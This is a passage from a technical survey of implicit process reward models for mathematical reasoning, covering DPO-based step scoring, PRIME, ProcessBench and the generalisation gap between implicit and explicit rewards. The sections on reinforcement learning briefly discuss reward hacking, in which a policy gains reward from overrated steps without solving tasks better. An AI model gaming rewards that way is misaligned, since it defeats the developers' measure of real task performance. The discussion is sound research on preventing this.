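AutoPSV trains a model to predict success from partial solutions, then uses that model's predictions as step labels. Both reimplemented baselines used the same problems and solutions as the implicit scorers.

The DPO version beat Math-Shepherd in eight of the nine combinations and tied in the ninth. Each accuracy has a standard error of up to about 2 points, and all nine combinations share the same problems, so the consistency is better evidence than any single difference. Two public process reward models, trained on other data, averaged 49.1, which is close enough to the DPO version's average that the ranking could change on another test set. The KTO version did worse than Math-Shepherd, so the form of the reward is not enough to make a good scorer.

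Without further training, ranking solutions by the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct assigns to their steps gave an average of 45.8, 6.7 points above a single attempt. Training with DPO added another 4.6 points. Some of the scorer's ability therefore came from the model's earlier training, which had included preference learning.

#### Dropping the reference model

Yuan and colleagues found that the DPO scorer lost no accuracy when they ignored the reference model at selection time, or left it out of training as well. They suggest that a strong reference model already gives good steps high probabilities, so dividing by those probabilities removes useful information.

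They also argue that the proposition still holds without a reference model, because leaving it out is equivalent to using a uniform one, whose log-probability is a constant that cancels. The constant cancels only between texts of equal length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and $\beta=0.05$, a uniform reference model adds about 0.58 to the score for each token, so ten extra tokens change a step's score by about 5.8. Leaving the reference model out worked in these tests, but it adds a dependence on length to the scores.

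#### What the scorer costs

Math-Shepherd needed up to 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version to collect data and train, because it sampled completions after every step. Once trained, the implicit scorer takes more computation to use than an ordinary process reward model, because every solution has to pass through two models. Generating and scoring solutions took about 50% more GPU time when Mistral 7B was the generator, and about 10% more with Llama 3.1 70B, where generation takes up most of the GPU time.

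The cross-entropy loss also made better use of scarce data. It produced a useful scorer from one solution per problem, whereas DPO can't train on such data because it needs pairs of solutions. With two solutions per problem, DPO had too few pairs and trained poorly. For both losses, adding solutions to each problem tended to help more than adding problems.

Majority voting, which chooses the most common final answer among the samples and needs no scorer, is a harder test than a single attempt. On their own, the cross-entropy and KTO scorers did worse than majority voting. Both did better than voting when Yuan and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Cross-entropy was the most accurate of the four losses with this method.

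#### Adding step labels

If a scorer trained on final answers lacks information about steps, step labels should improve it. Yuan and colleagues continued training the DPO version on Math-Shepherd's step labels and found no gain. The nine accuracies average 50.4 before this training and 50.1 after it. (The 2024 version prints averages of 49.3 and 49.2 in this comparison, which do not match the accuracies beside them.)

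They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since their labels were noisy and their training method may have been a poor choice. The printed loss depends on the absolute value of a step's reward, so if a good step's reward is negative, training would push it further down. Unless the formula is a misprint, the experiment was therefore a weak test of step labels.

### Good scorers can be poor solvers

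A scorer of this kind is still a language model and can write solutions itself. Yuan and colleagues had each trained model solve MATH-500 directly, and the results ran against the usual expectation that a better reward model is also a better policy:

| Training loss | Accuracy when solving | Average when selecting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| DPO | 25.8 | 50.4 |
| NCA | 35.6 | 49.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 28.6 | 48.4 |
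| KTO | 46.6 | 45.7 |

DPO produced the best scorer but the worst solver, with solving accuracy falling by 19.4 points, or 97 of the 500 problems, far too many to attribute to chance. KTO produced the weakest scorer and was the only loss that did not reduce solving accuracy, although it gained only seven problems. NCA came second in both rankings, so they are not exact opposites.

DPO's theory treats the policy and the reward model as one object, which is algebraically correct. At the exact optimum, the model also works well as both, as the best policy does in the egg problem.

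When training has not reached the optimum, scoring and solving test the model on different texts. To score well, the model must correctly rank solutions written by some generator, and only the differences between their rewards matter. When the model solves problems, it samples from its own distribution, so the result depends on how much probability it gives to every text it could write, including texts unlike any in the training pairs.

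Suppose the egg model can also write some nonsense, D, to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a million. After training, the policy writes A with probability 0.05, C with 0.02, B with 0.0001 and D the rest of the time. A and C have each lost 90% of their probability, but B has lost far more, so both right solutions still outscore B by about 2.85 with $\beta=0.5$. This policy almost never makes a mistake when scoring the reference model's samples, but its own solutions are right 7% of the time. The DPO loss on pairs of right and wrong solutions would be low because none of the pairs include D.

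This example shows one way the two abilities could separate, but we cannot tell from the measured accuracies whether this happened to the DPO scorer. KTO's results would follow if its training had changed the model only slightly. DPO raised accuracy in several of the experiments described earlier, so the fall here is not typical of it. Yuan and colleagues were training a scorer, using one base model and a small $\beta$, and other settings might have preserved its ability to solve problems.

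Even one clear counterexample matters in practice, because developers often monitor DPO training by the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. If they choose the checkpoint with the highest share, they may get a model that is better at scoring solutions but worse at solving problems. Liu and colleagues saw a related pattern in their query-only model, where the implicit reward of its outputs rose while its accuracy fell.

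### A verifier separate from the generator

Developers can avoid this conflict by training two copies of the model, a generator to write solutions and a verifier to score them. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) did this before the work on implicit process rewards. In each round, it samples 16 solutions per problem and checks them. The generator trains on the correct solutions. The verifier trains on all of them, using DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem.

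After three cycles, the generator writes many candidate solutions to each test problem and the verifier chooses among them. With Llama 2 and CodeLlama models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are now old, accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher on mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher on code than with earlier methods of self-improvement and verification. Hosseini and colleagues also found that DPO trained better verifiers than the usual combination of a language-modelling loss and a correct-or-incorrect classifier. They trained with low-rank adapters, which add a small number of trainable parameters to a frozen model.

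V-STaR scores whole solutions and ranks them by the verifier's probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ without dividing by the reference model's, so its ranking can differ from ranking by the log-ratio. In the earlier problem with a 2% success rate and two solutions, the best policy at $\beta=0.5$ still gives the wrong solution more probability, so V-STaR's rule would select it, while the log-ratio is higher for the right one. V-STaR's success, like Yuan and colleagues' test without the reference model, suggests that such cases did not dominate in practice.

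### Step scores during reinforcement learning

Process rewards might help most in reinforcement learning, where an answer check gives one signal for hundreds of tokens. A fixed reward model is risky there because the policy can drift towards text that the model scores too highly. Updating an ordinary process reward model as the policy changes would require new step labels. An implicit one can be updated with only final-answer checks on the policy's latest solutions, which the training loop already produces.

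Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built this idea into a method called PRIME. It starts with three copies of one fine-tuned model. One is the policy, another is the scorer $\pi_\phi$, and the third stays fixed as the reference model. Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks them.
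2. A filter removes problems on which the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.
3. The scorer learns from the verdicts with the cross-entropy loss, and the log-ratio of scorer to reference model gives each token a reward.
4. The policy learns from the token rewards and the verdicts together.

For token $t$ of a solution with $T$ tokens, the quantity that tells the policy how strongly to reinforce the token is

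$$A_t=\sum_{s=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,s-t}\big(\hat r_s-b\big)+\big(r_o-b_o\big)$$

Here $\hat r_s$ is the implicit reward of token $s$ and $r_o$ is the result of the answer check. The baselines $b$ and $b_o$ are averages over the other three solutions to the problem, and $\gamma$ discounts later tokens.

#### Results of PRIME

Cui and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math 7B with PRIME and, for comparison, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm using only answer checks. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 240 training steps.

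| Benchmark | Before training | Answer checks only | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Average | 28.8 | 38.1 | 41.0 |

The paper reports an average of 36.9 for the run with answer checks only, but that run's seven benchmark scores average 38.1, so PRIME's lead at this point is 2.9 points instead of 4.1. PRIME did at least as well on every benchmark and reached the same training reward with 2.5 times fewer samples. With further training, its average rose to about 44.

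The scorer worked best when it started as a copy of the fine-tuned model and kept learning during the run. Starting from a scorer already trained on extra solutions gave worse results. This supports the argument for fresh data and means PRIME can skip a separate stage of reward-model training.

#### What the extra reward contributes

The formula allows an explanation for PRIME's gains other than better information about individual steps. With $\gamma=1$ and ignoring the baseline $b$, the implicit rewards from token $t$ onwards sum to $\hat r(x,y)-q_{t-1}$, the reward of the whole solution minus the score of the text before token $t$. In policy-gradient methods, subtracting a quantity that depends only on earlier text doesn't change the average update, so on average the token rewards have the same effect as a second reward for the whole solution. Dividing that reward among tokens changes only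 the noise in the updates.

Discounting changes this result, and so does subtracting the baseline $b$ at every token, which makes the advantage depend on how many tokens follow. One could isolate the effect of token-level credit by comparing PRIME with a run that adds the scorer's rating of the whole solution as a single reward at the end.

Cui and colleagues say that online updates fundamentally mitigate reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the task better. *Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels*, which proposes a competing method, describes implicit rewards as susceptible to it. One cause, according to the survey of post-training by Wang and colleagues, is summing imperfect step rewards, because the errors accumulate and the policy can gain reward from overrated steps. PURE replaces the sum with the lowest step reward, so several overrated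 steps cannot offset a bad one. PRIME keeps the sum and relies on the answer checks and the updated scorer to correct its errors.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents, which act in an environment over many turns. It treats each action as a step, trains the scorer on pairs of trajectories with the DPO loss, and uses the previous policy as the reference model. The paper notes that PRIME handles only binary outcomes. It shows that the loss amounts to a Bradley-Terry model with a reward for each step. However, the earlier cautions about ambiguous credit and random observations still apply.

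### Finding the first wrong step

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning test step scores only indirectly. A scorer could choose good solutions by recognising right answers or typical wording, even if it cannot locate the errors in the others. *ProcessBench* (2024) introduced a more direct test, in which a model must find the earliest error in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. The problems range from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions.

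*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the main score, F1, as the harmonic mean of two accuracies. The first is the share of solutions with an error in which the model finds the exact step where the error occurs. The second is the share of correct solutions that the model accepts. A model that accepts every solution scores 0 because it finds no errors. A model that accepts 60% of the correct solutions and locates 16% of the errors scores about 25 out of 100.

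That is roughly the level of the implicit process reward model in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026). Its F1 depends somewhat on the score used to judge a step:

| Score used | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the end of the step | 30.3 | 28.2 | 19.9 | 16.9 | 23.8 |
| The step alone | 30.3 | 31.0 | 21.5 | 18.8 | 25.4 |

The advantage of scoring the step alone fits the theory. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, and several good steps raise the chance of success to 50%. With $\beta=0.5$ and a reward of 1 or 0, the total $q$ rises from 0 to about 0.69. A fatal error then lowers it to −0.03, which looks unremarkable because it is so close to the starting value. The faulty step's own score is about −0.72, which stands out.

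Scoring single steps does not help if the fatal error comes first. On the same problem, a fatal first step scores only −0.03, because the reference model was likely to fail anyway. On a problem with a 99% success rate, it scores −0.996. No single threshold suits both problems, which may contribute to the low F1 on the harder problems, though errors on those problems are also harder to recognise.

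A scorer with continuous outputs needs a threshold to turn them into verdicts. For the implicit model, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the threshold that gives the best F1 on ProcessBench's MATH problems. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), which tests ordinary outcome reward models by how much their score changes over a step, tunes both the threshold and how the change is measured on the benchmark's GSM8K problems. Both papers tune on part of the test data, so these models' results on those problems are somewhat optimistic.

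Some of the failures also occur because ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the first error, whereas an implicit score need not be low for an error that the model usually repairs.

Weak training is another possible cause. Token-level implicit rewards can fit the training data well but often generalise poorly, according to theoretical work cited in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026). The paper attributes the noise to trying to infer credit for every token from a single outcome. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* reports that its variant, IPVRM, which learns the value of unfinished solutions, found errors more reliably than both the earlier implicit model and a DPO-trained reward model under either scoring method. The comparison comes from IPVRM's developers, but it suggests that the low scores are due at least partly to how the model learns,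 and that a log-ratio can locate errors better than it has so far after training on final answers.

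## How implicit and explicit reward models rank unseen solutions

Developers commonly turn a language model into a reward model either by using the implicit reward or by adding a layer that outputs a score, as in the older pipeline. When both versions start from the same base model and train on the same preference pairs with the same logistic loss, any difference in how they rank new solutions must come from how they compute the reward.

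### Two ways to read a reward from one network

A language model computes a hidden state at each token of a text. This state is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that represents the text so far. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the state by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities.

An explicit reward model replaces this matrix with a single trainable vector $u$. If $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state after the last token of the solution, the reward is the dot product

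$$r(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y)$$

The implicit reward keeps the unembedding matrix and sums the log-ratios of the solution's tokens, scaled by $\beta$. It therefore depends on the solution's specific tokens as well as on the hidden states, while the explicit reward depends on the tokens only through the final hidden state.

Reward models are usually judged by ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen solution gets the higher reward. Ties count as half, and random guessing gives 50%. A log-ratio can express the same preferences as any reward function, by the representation theorem, so if an implicit reward model is less accurate than an explicit one, the likely cause is what the network learns from a limited number of pairs.

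### Early evidence from chat and summaries

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit reward models using three instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others.

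On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two models were about even, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate more than 90% of the time. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case. It also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses changed, to ones written by a different model.

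The datasets covered chat, instruction following and summarisation. Lin and colleagues list reasoning and code among the applications they did not study, so their results do not show whether the same gap exists for worked solutions. They also trained the implicit models for two passes over the data and the explicit ones for one, with different learning rates.

### How one update spreads to other wordings

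Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the gap. They calculated how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To simplify the formulas, they assumed that training changes only the last layer (the vector $u$ or the unembedding matrix) and leaves the hidden states fixed.

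For the explicit model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta g\;h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the weight of the pair, as in the DPO gradient. The reward of the new response rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. Hidden states encode much of a text's meaning, so an update can carry over to a response that shares no words with the training pair.

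For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta\hat r(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta g\beta^2\big[S(y_w)-S(y_l)\big],\qquad S(v)=\sum_{k,m}\rho_{k,m}(v)\;h(\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\cdot h(x,v_{<m})$$

The sum compares every position $k$ in the new response with every position $m$ in the training response $v$. Each comparison has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the tokens themselves:

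$$\rho_{k,m}(v)=\mathbb 1[\bar y_k=v_m]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<m})-\pi(v_m\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_a\pi(a\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(a\mid x,v_{<m})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is positive when the tokens are the same and can be negative when they differ.

Suppose that at some point in both texts, the model would write "so" with probability 0.5, "hence" with 0.4 and "then" with 0.1. The chosen training solution continues with "so". If the new solution also continues with "so", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. If it continues with "hence", the coefficient is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. When the hidden states are similar, the update raises the reward of "so" at this position and lowers the reward of "hence", although the two words mean the same thing.

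Because next-token probabilities must add up to 1, making a word such as "so" more likely in the preferred solution takes probability from the alternatives, and the most likely alternatives are often synonyms. In the rejected solution, lowering the probability of one wording of an error can raise the probability of another.

The total change is the sum of thousands of such comparisons, and we cannot tell from the formula alone whether a rewritten solution gains or loses overall. When the whole network trains, the hidden states also change. This adds terms that depend on the architecture and could help what the model learns from one wording transfer to another. Razin and colleagues rely on experiments to show that these terms do not cancel the effect.

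#### Responses made of unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues compare implicit and explicit reward models in a simplified setting where the hidden states are fixed, every response is a single token, and both models can fit the training pairs perfectly. They prove that on test pairs in which neither token appeared as a response in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however long training continues. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the widest-margin linear separator of the training pairs ranks correctly.

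For one-token responses, the difference between two log-probabilities depends only on the two corresponding rows of the unembedding matrix, because the normalising term cancels. Each training pair therefore changes only the rows of its own two tokens. The rows for unseen tokens never change, so those tokens' implicit rewards remain tied. The explicit model applies the same vector $u$ to every response, and each training pair changes $u$, so training can also change the rewards of unseen responses.

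If "31" and "thirty-one" were both single tokens, training an implicit model to prefer "31" to "30" would not help it rank "thirty-one" above "thirty". But real solutions share most of their tokens with other solutions, and in longer texts the normalising terms no longer cancel after the first difference. The theorem illustrates a mechanism in an extreme case and does not predict accuracy on mathematics. Its guarantee for the explicit model also holds only if the hidden states separate right from wrong answers in the new wording.

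### Tests with reworded responses

To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, then trained all the parameters of four models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to prefer agreement. They tested the models on both the original responses and rewordings with the same meanings. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, including on new prompts. On the reworded responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%.

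A score of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit models had learned something that reversed the ranking. The choice of phrases may explain much of this. Among the training responses, only those that disagreed began with "My", as in "My judgement: no", but both of the new agreeing responses began with it too. A model that had learned only to avoid this opening could therefore rank nearly all the new pairs the wrong way round. The experiment confirms that the implicit reward can depend on wording instead of meaning, but the 2% figure is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary rewording.

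#### Results on chat, mathematics and code

A larger experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three training runs each, and two training sets, one of 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and the other of 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a collection of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Razin and colleagues distinguished token-level shifts, where responses have similar content but different wording, from domain shifts, where the subject changes. They also tested a third kind of reward model, whose reward is the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether a solution is correct. The table gives average ranking accuracy in per cent.

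| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Yes/no question | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
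| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

The fifth row matters most for reasoning. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit reward ranked held-out pairs from that collection as well as the explicit model did. On mathematics pairs from RewardBench, another test set for reward models, its accuracy fell almost to chance. The yes/no model also relies on token probabilities, but it kept most of its accuracy. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring a solution by the probabilities of its own tokens.

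Razin and colleagues treat the move from RewardMATH to RewardBench as a token-level shift. But whereas their paraphrases reword the same solutions, RewardBench contains different solutions, and it may also differ from RewardMATH in problems, kinds of errors and authorship. The explicit model was slightly more accurate on RewardBench than on its own held-out data, so the RewardBench pairs must contain some difference, not necessarily the correctness of the reasoning, that is easy to detect from the final hidden state.

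Another result on the same RewardBench pairs is hard to explain by wording alone. Implicit models trained on UltraFeedback, which is mostly chat, ranked these mathematics pairs with 73.7% accuracy, against 51.3% for explicit models. The implicit models ranked the pairs much more accurately after training on chat than after training on mathematics. Razin and colleagues leave it to later work to explain why implicit rewards sometimes do better on a new subject.

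The results were milder on the controlled paraphrases. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the UltraFeedback responses in other English words, accuracy fell by about 6.5 points for both kinds of model, from 75.2% to 68.7% for the explicit models and from 64.6% to 57.9% for the implicit ones. Translation into French or Spanish lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models and only about 3 for the implicit ones. The explicit models were still more accurate on all three versions, but they had already led on the original text. Razin and colleagues explain that earlier lead by noting that held-out responses also use different words from the training responses, so the original test is itself close to a token-level shift.

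That explanation is plausible, but it does not fit well with the near-tie that Lin and colleagues found on held-out data. The small training set may be part of the reason, since 2,000 pairs leave a lot of vocabulary unseen.

The implicit reward's advantage is also uneven when models are tested on a subject they weren't trained on. For models trained on RewardMATH, the advantage comes entirely from code, where the implicit reward scored 74.0% and the explicit reward 60.4%. On the four chat tests, both did slightly worse than guessing, and the implicit reward scored lower on each. "Comparable or better" fairly describes the average, but training on mathematics did not help either kind of model rank chat responses.

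Razin and colleagues also tested two other differences between the models. They averaged the hidden states of all tokens in the explicit model and removed the reference model from the implicit reward, but each type of model still behaved as before. They ran these tests only with Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback. Changing the learning rate or $\beta$ for the same model did not alter the pattern either.

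### Is it harder to learn a generator than a checker?

A rival explanation, based on the generation-verification gap described earlier, is that an implicit reward model has a harder task because its probabilities must both score solutions and generate them. Swamy and colleagues add that the log-ratio of an early token must account for everything that could follow it, as a soft Q-function does, while an explicit model scores only the finished text.

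In one set of experiments, researchers used Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained three kinds of model from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and the same data: explicit reward models; models that score a text by the sum of its token log-probabilities; and DPO models, which subtract the reference model's log-probabilities from that sum. The explicit models were the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by the log-probability models and then the DPO models. The order was the same when the models were used to select among sampled summaries.

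To see how this affects the trained policy, Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the explicit reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst summaries for each post. This produced better summaries than DPO on the original pairs, although the reward model had learned from the same human preferences. They attribute the improvement to the gap between checking and generating, since a simple checker takes fewer examples to learn than a generator.

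If that is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as complex as generating. They tried two such tasks:

- With summaries of only two words, there is little to plan. The extra round with a reward model raised the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
- With ROUGE-L as the reward, a summary scores well if it repeats the words of a human-written reference in order. A checker would have to know the reference, and a model that knew it could simply write it out. The extra round brought no improvement.

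In the ordinary summarisation task, the advantage was 10 to 12 points and stayed roughly constant as Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data. The contrast supports their explanation for differences between policies. Sensitivity to wording could also explain the ROUGE-L result, since it does little harm when the reward depends on exact words. This explanation fits the two-word summaries less well, because the theorem on unseen tokens concerns even shorter responses. But Swamy and colleagues measured win rates for those summaries, not how accurately each reward ranked unseen pairs, so the result does not directly test Razin and colleagues' account.

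#### Ranking without being able to generate

Razin and colleagues reply that an implicit reward can be a perfect checker while its model remains a very poor generator. Suppose every correct solution must outscore every incorrect one by at least $\delta$. They prove that this is possible even if the model's chance of writing a correct solution satisfies

$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

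The optimal policy from DPO's derivation can rank solutions correctly by implicit reward even when it rarely produces a correct one. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the reward is 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy solves the problem about seven times in a billion attempts. Yet the implicit reward of every correct solution is exactly 1 higher than that of every incorrect one.

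The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training will find it from a few thousand pairs. Swamy and colleagues' claim is about how much data learning requires, so the theorem alone does not refute it.

Razin and colleagues compared implicit and explicit reward models on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. When asked to write a route, the implicit model produced no valid route for any of the training or test networks.

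The experiment shows that a language model can learn to rank solutions through its log-ratios, the implicit reward, without learning to generate them. However, the task suits a reward that adds up token scores, because the model can detect an illegal move from two neighbouring points and the list of connections, and penalise it where it occurs. In a proof, an unpromising step may become apparent only much later, so generating could still make ranking harder to learn on other tasks.

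Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may contribute to the difference between policies trained with DPO and those trained with reinforcement learning. Their objection concerns ranking accuracy. Both groups offer explanations for the lower held-out accuracy of token-based rewards in summarisation. An experiment that controlled the wording of worked solutions while varying how hard they are to generate could distinguish between these explanations, but neither group ran one.

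#### Evidence from 2026

Later work adds some evidence on reasoning but does not resolve the dispute. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, includes the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B, an open model trained with DPO. On reasoning prompts, the implicit reward ranked 54.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 65.9% for an explicit model based on Qwen3 8B. When picking the best of several responses, it scored 29.4%, compared with 37.1% for an explicit model also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The training data differed in both comparisons, so we cannot attribute the gaps to the form of the reward. The benchmark also varies response style, and the preferred response is not necessarily the one with the right answer.

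*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* identifies a different weakness in step scores. Training fits only the log-ratios of complete solutions, so the log-ratios of unfinished solutions could be less accurate, even if every solution used familiar wording. This would not affect rankings of complete solutions.

### Labelling new data with the implicit reward

After DPO training, developers can use the implicit reward to label more preference pairs without training a separate reward model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one version of this method, called DICE. DICE samples 16 responses to each prompt from the latest model and ranks them by the log-ratio between that model and its predecessor. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The model is then trained on these pairs with DPO,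 after which it serves as the next reference model and generates new responses.

Two rounds of DPO on pairs labelled by the implicit reward raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr 7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for Llama 3 8B. These win rates are length-controlled, which corrects for the judge's preference for long responses. Another round of DPO on the original pairs instead helped much less, and a second such round reduced Zephyr's win rate to about 5%. These are chat results, and they show that labels from the implicit reward can be useful without new human judgements.

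Chen and colleagues also found a case in which the implicit reward ranks responses better than an explicit one. They took 500 pairs of responses written by the DPO model and asked GPT-4o which response in each pair was better. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choice in 69.8% of pairs. An explicit model trained from the same checkpoint on the same data matched it in 62.4%, and another trained on 555,000 pairs matched it in 65.6%. This may be because a model's own samples use wording that its log-ratios already handle well.

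Other results favour explicit reward models. After two rounds of a similar procedure with Gemma 2B, Lin and colleagues reached a length-controlled win rate of 13.9% with an explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. They used prompts that had not appeared in the reward models' training, while Chen and colleagues reused prompts from the original preference data. Swamy and colleagues also found explicit models clearly better at ranking samples from a DPO policy. We therefore can't safely assume that the implicit reward generally ranks its own model's outputs better than an explicit reward model does.

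#### How errors can grow

The labels in this procedure depend on what the model has already learned, so they can strengthen its mistakes. The effect has a simple form if we assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the implicit reward, that $\beta$ stays the same and that every round reaches its optimum. The first DPO model $\pi_1$ differs from its reference model $\pi_0$ by the ratio $\pi_1/\pi_0$. Each further round multiplies the probabilities by the same ratio and rescales:

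$$\pi_{t}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{t}$$

Two more rounds therefore have the same effect as training on the original implicit reward with $\beta$ reduced to a third, and they add no information about which solutions are correct.

Suppose the first round of training goes wrong in the egg problem and changes the probabilities of A, B and C from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The implicit reward now ranks B first, although B's answer is wrong. One round of self-labelling raises B's probability to 0.69, and a second raises it to 0.83. If the first round had instead lowered B's probability, further rounds would have lowered it more.

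Real training departs from these assumptions. The procedure always labels the highest-scoring response as chosen, and new samples can change how the network generalises, which may explain DICE's gains. But Chen and colleagues did encounter growing biases. With the unadjusted implicit reward, chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. They subtracted a penalty proportional to length, tuned to nearly eliminate the average difference. In one round of training Zephyr on self-labelled data alone, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%.

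They also mixed in pairs from the original preference data so that the model didn't rely only on its own preference labels. An even mix of original and new data worked best for Zephyr. Even with both measures, performance did not keep improving after three rounds.

For problems with checkable answers, a checker can label the solutions and will catch cases like solution B. Self-labelling would be more useful for proofs and explanations that no program can grade, but developers also have no easy way to notice when the labels for these have started to favour a recurring error.

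### Equivalent proofs and calculations

If the objective rewards only correctness, "3×12=36, 36−5=31" and "12+12+12=36, so 31 are left" should score equally at the optimum, as A and C do. Any difference between their scores is an error in the learned reward. This error becomes harmful when it is larger than the difference in score between a right and a wrong solution.

Short calculations may be less vulnerable to rewording than proofs. Rewording the sentences around a calculation often leaves the decisive numbers unchanged, so a model that has learned to prefer 31 to 30 in one context may do so in a similar one. The risk is greater when the result takes another form, such as 1/2 instead of 0.5. Two equivalent proofs can use different variable names, prove their intermediate claims in a different order, or argue from the contrapositive, so they may share few of the token sequences that training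 gave high or low rewards.

These expectations follow from the learning-dynamics argument, and the fall from 97.2% to 51.5% makes them a serious concern, but Razin and colleagues did not test paraphrased mathematical solutions. A direct test would take a sound and a flawed solution to the same problem, paraphrase each several times, and check whether every sound version outscores every flawed one. The paraphrases would need careful checking, since changing a single sign can invalidate a proof. In the chat experiment, a language model flagged 9 of 400 paraphrases as possibly changing the meaning, and small changes in meaning are more likely to matter in mathematics.

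Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source is a poor guide to accuracy on solutions from other sources. Both kinds of reward model scored about 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but one of them failed on RewardBench. A developer who plans to use an implicit reward on human-written proofs or another model's solutions should therefore first measure its accuracy on that kind of text.

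## Why DPO can make correct solutions less probable

DPO often lowers the probability of the correct solutions it trains on. The loss permits this because it depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards in a pair. Suppose a developer trains the egg model with $\beta=0.5$ on the single pair of A over B. Training could end at any of these policies:

| | A | B | C | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
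| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.693 |
| C unchanged | 0.711 | 0.089 | 0.200 | 0.376 |
| A and B both lower | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.550 | 0.376 |
| A and B almost gone | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.910 | 0.376 |

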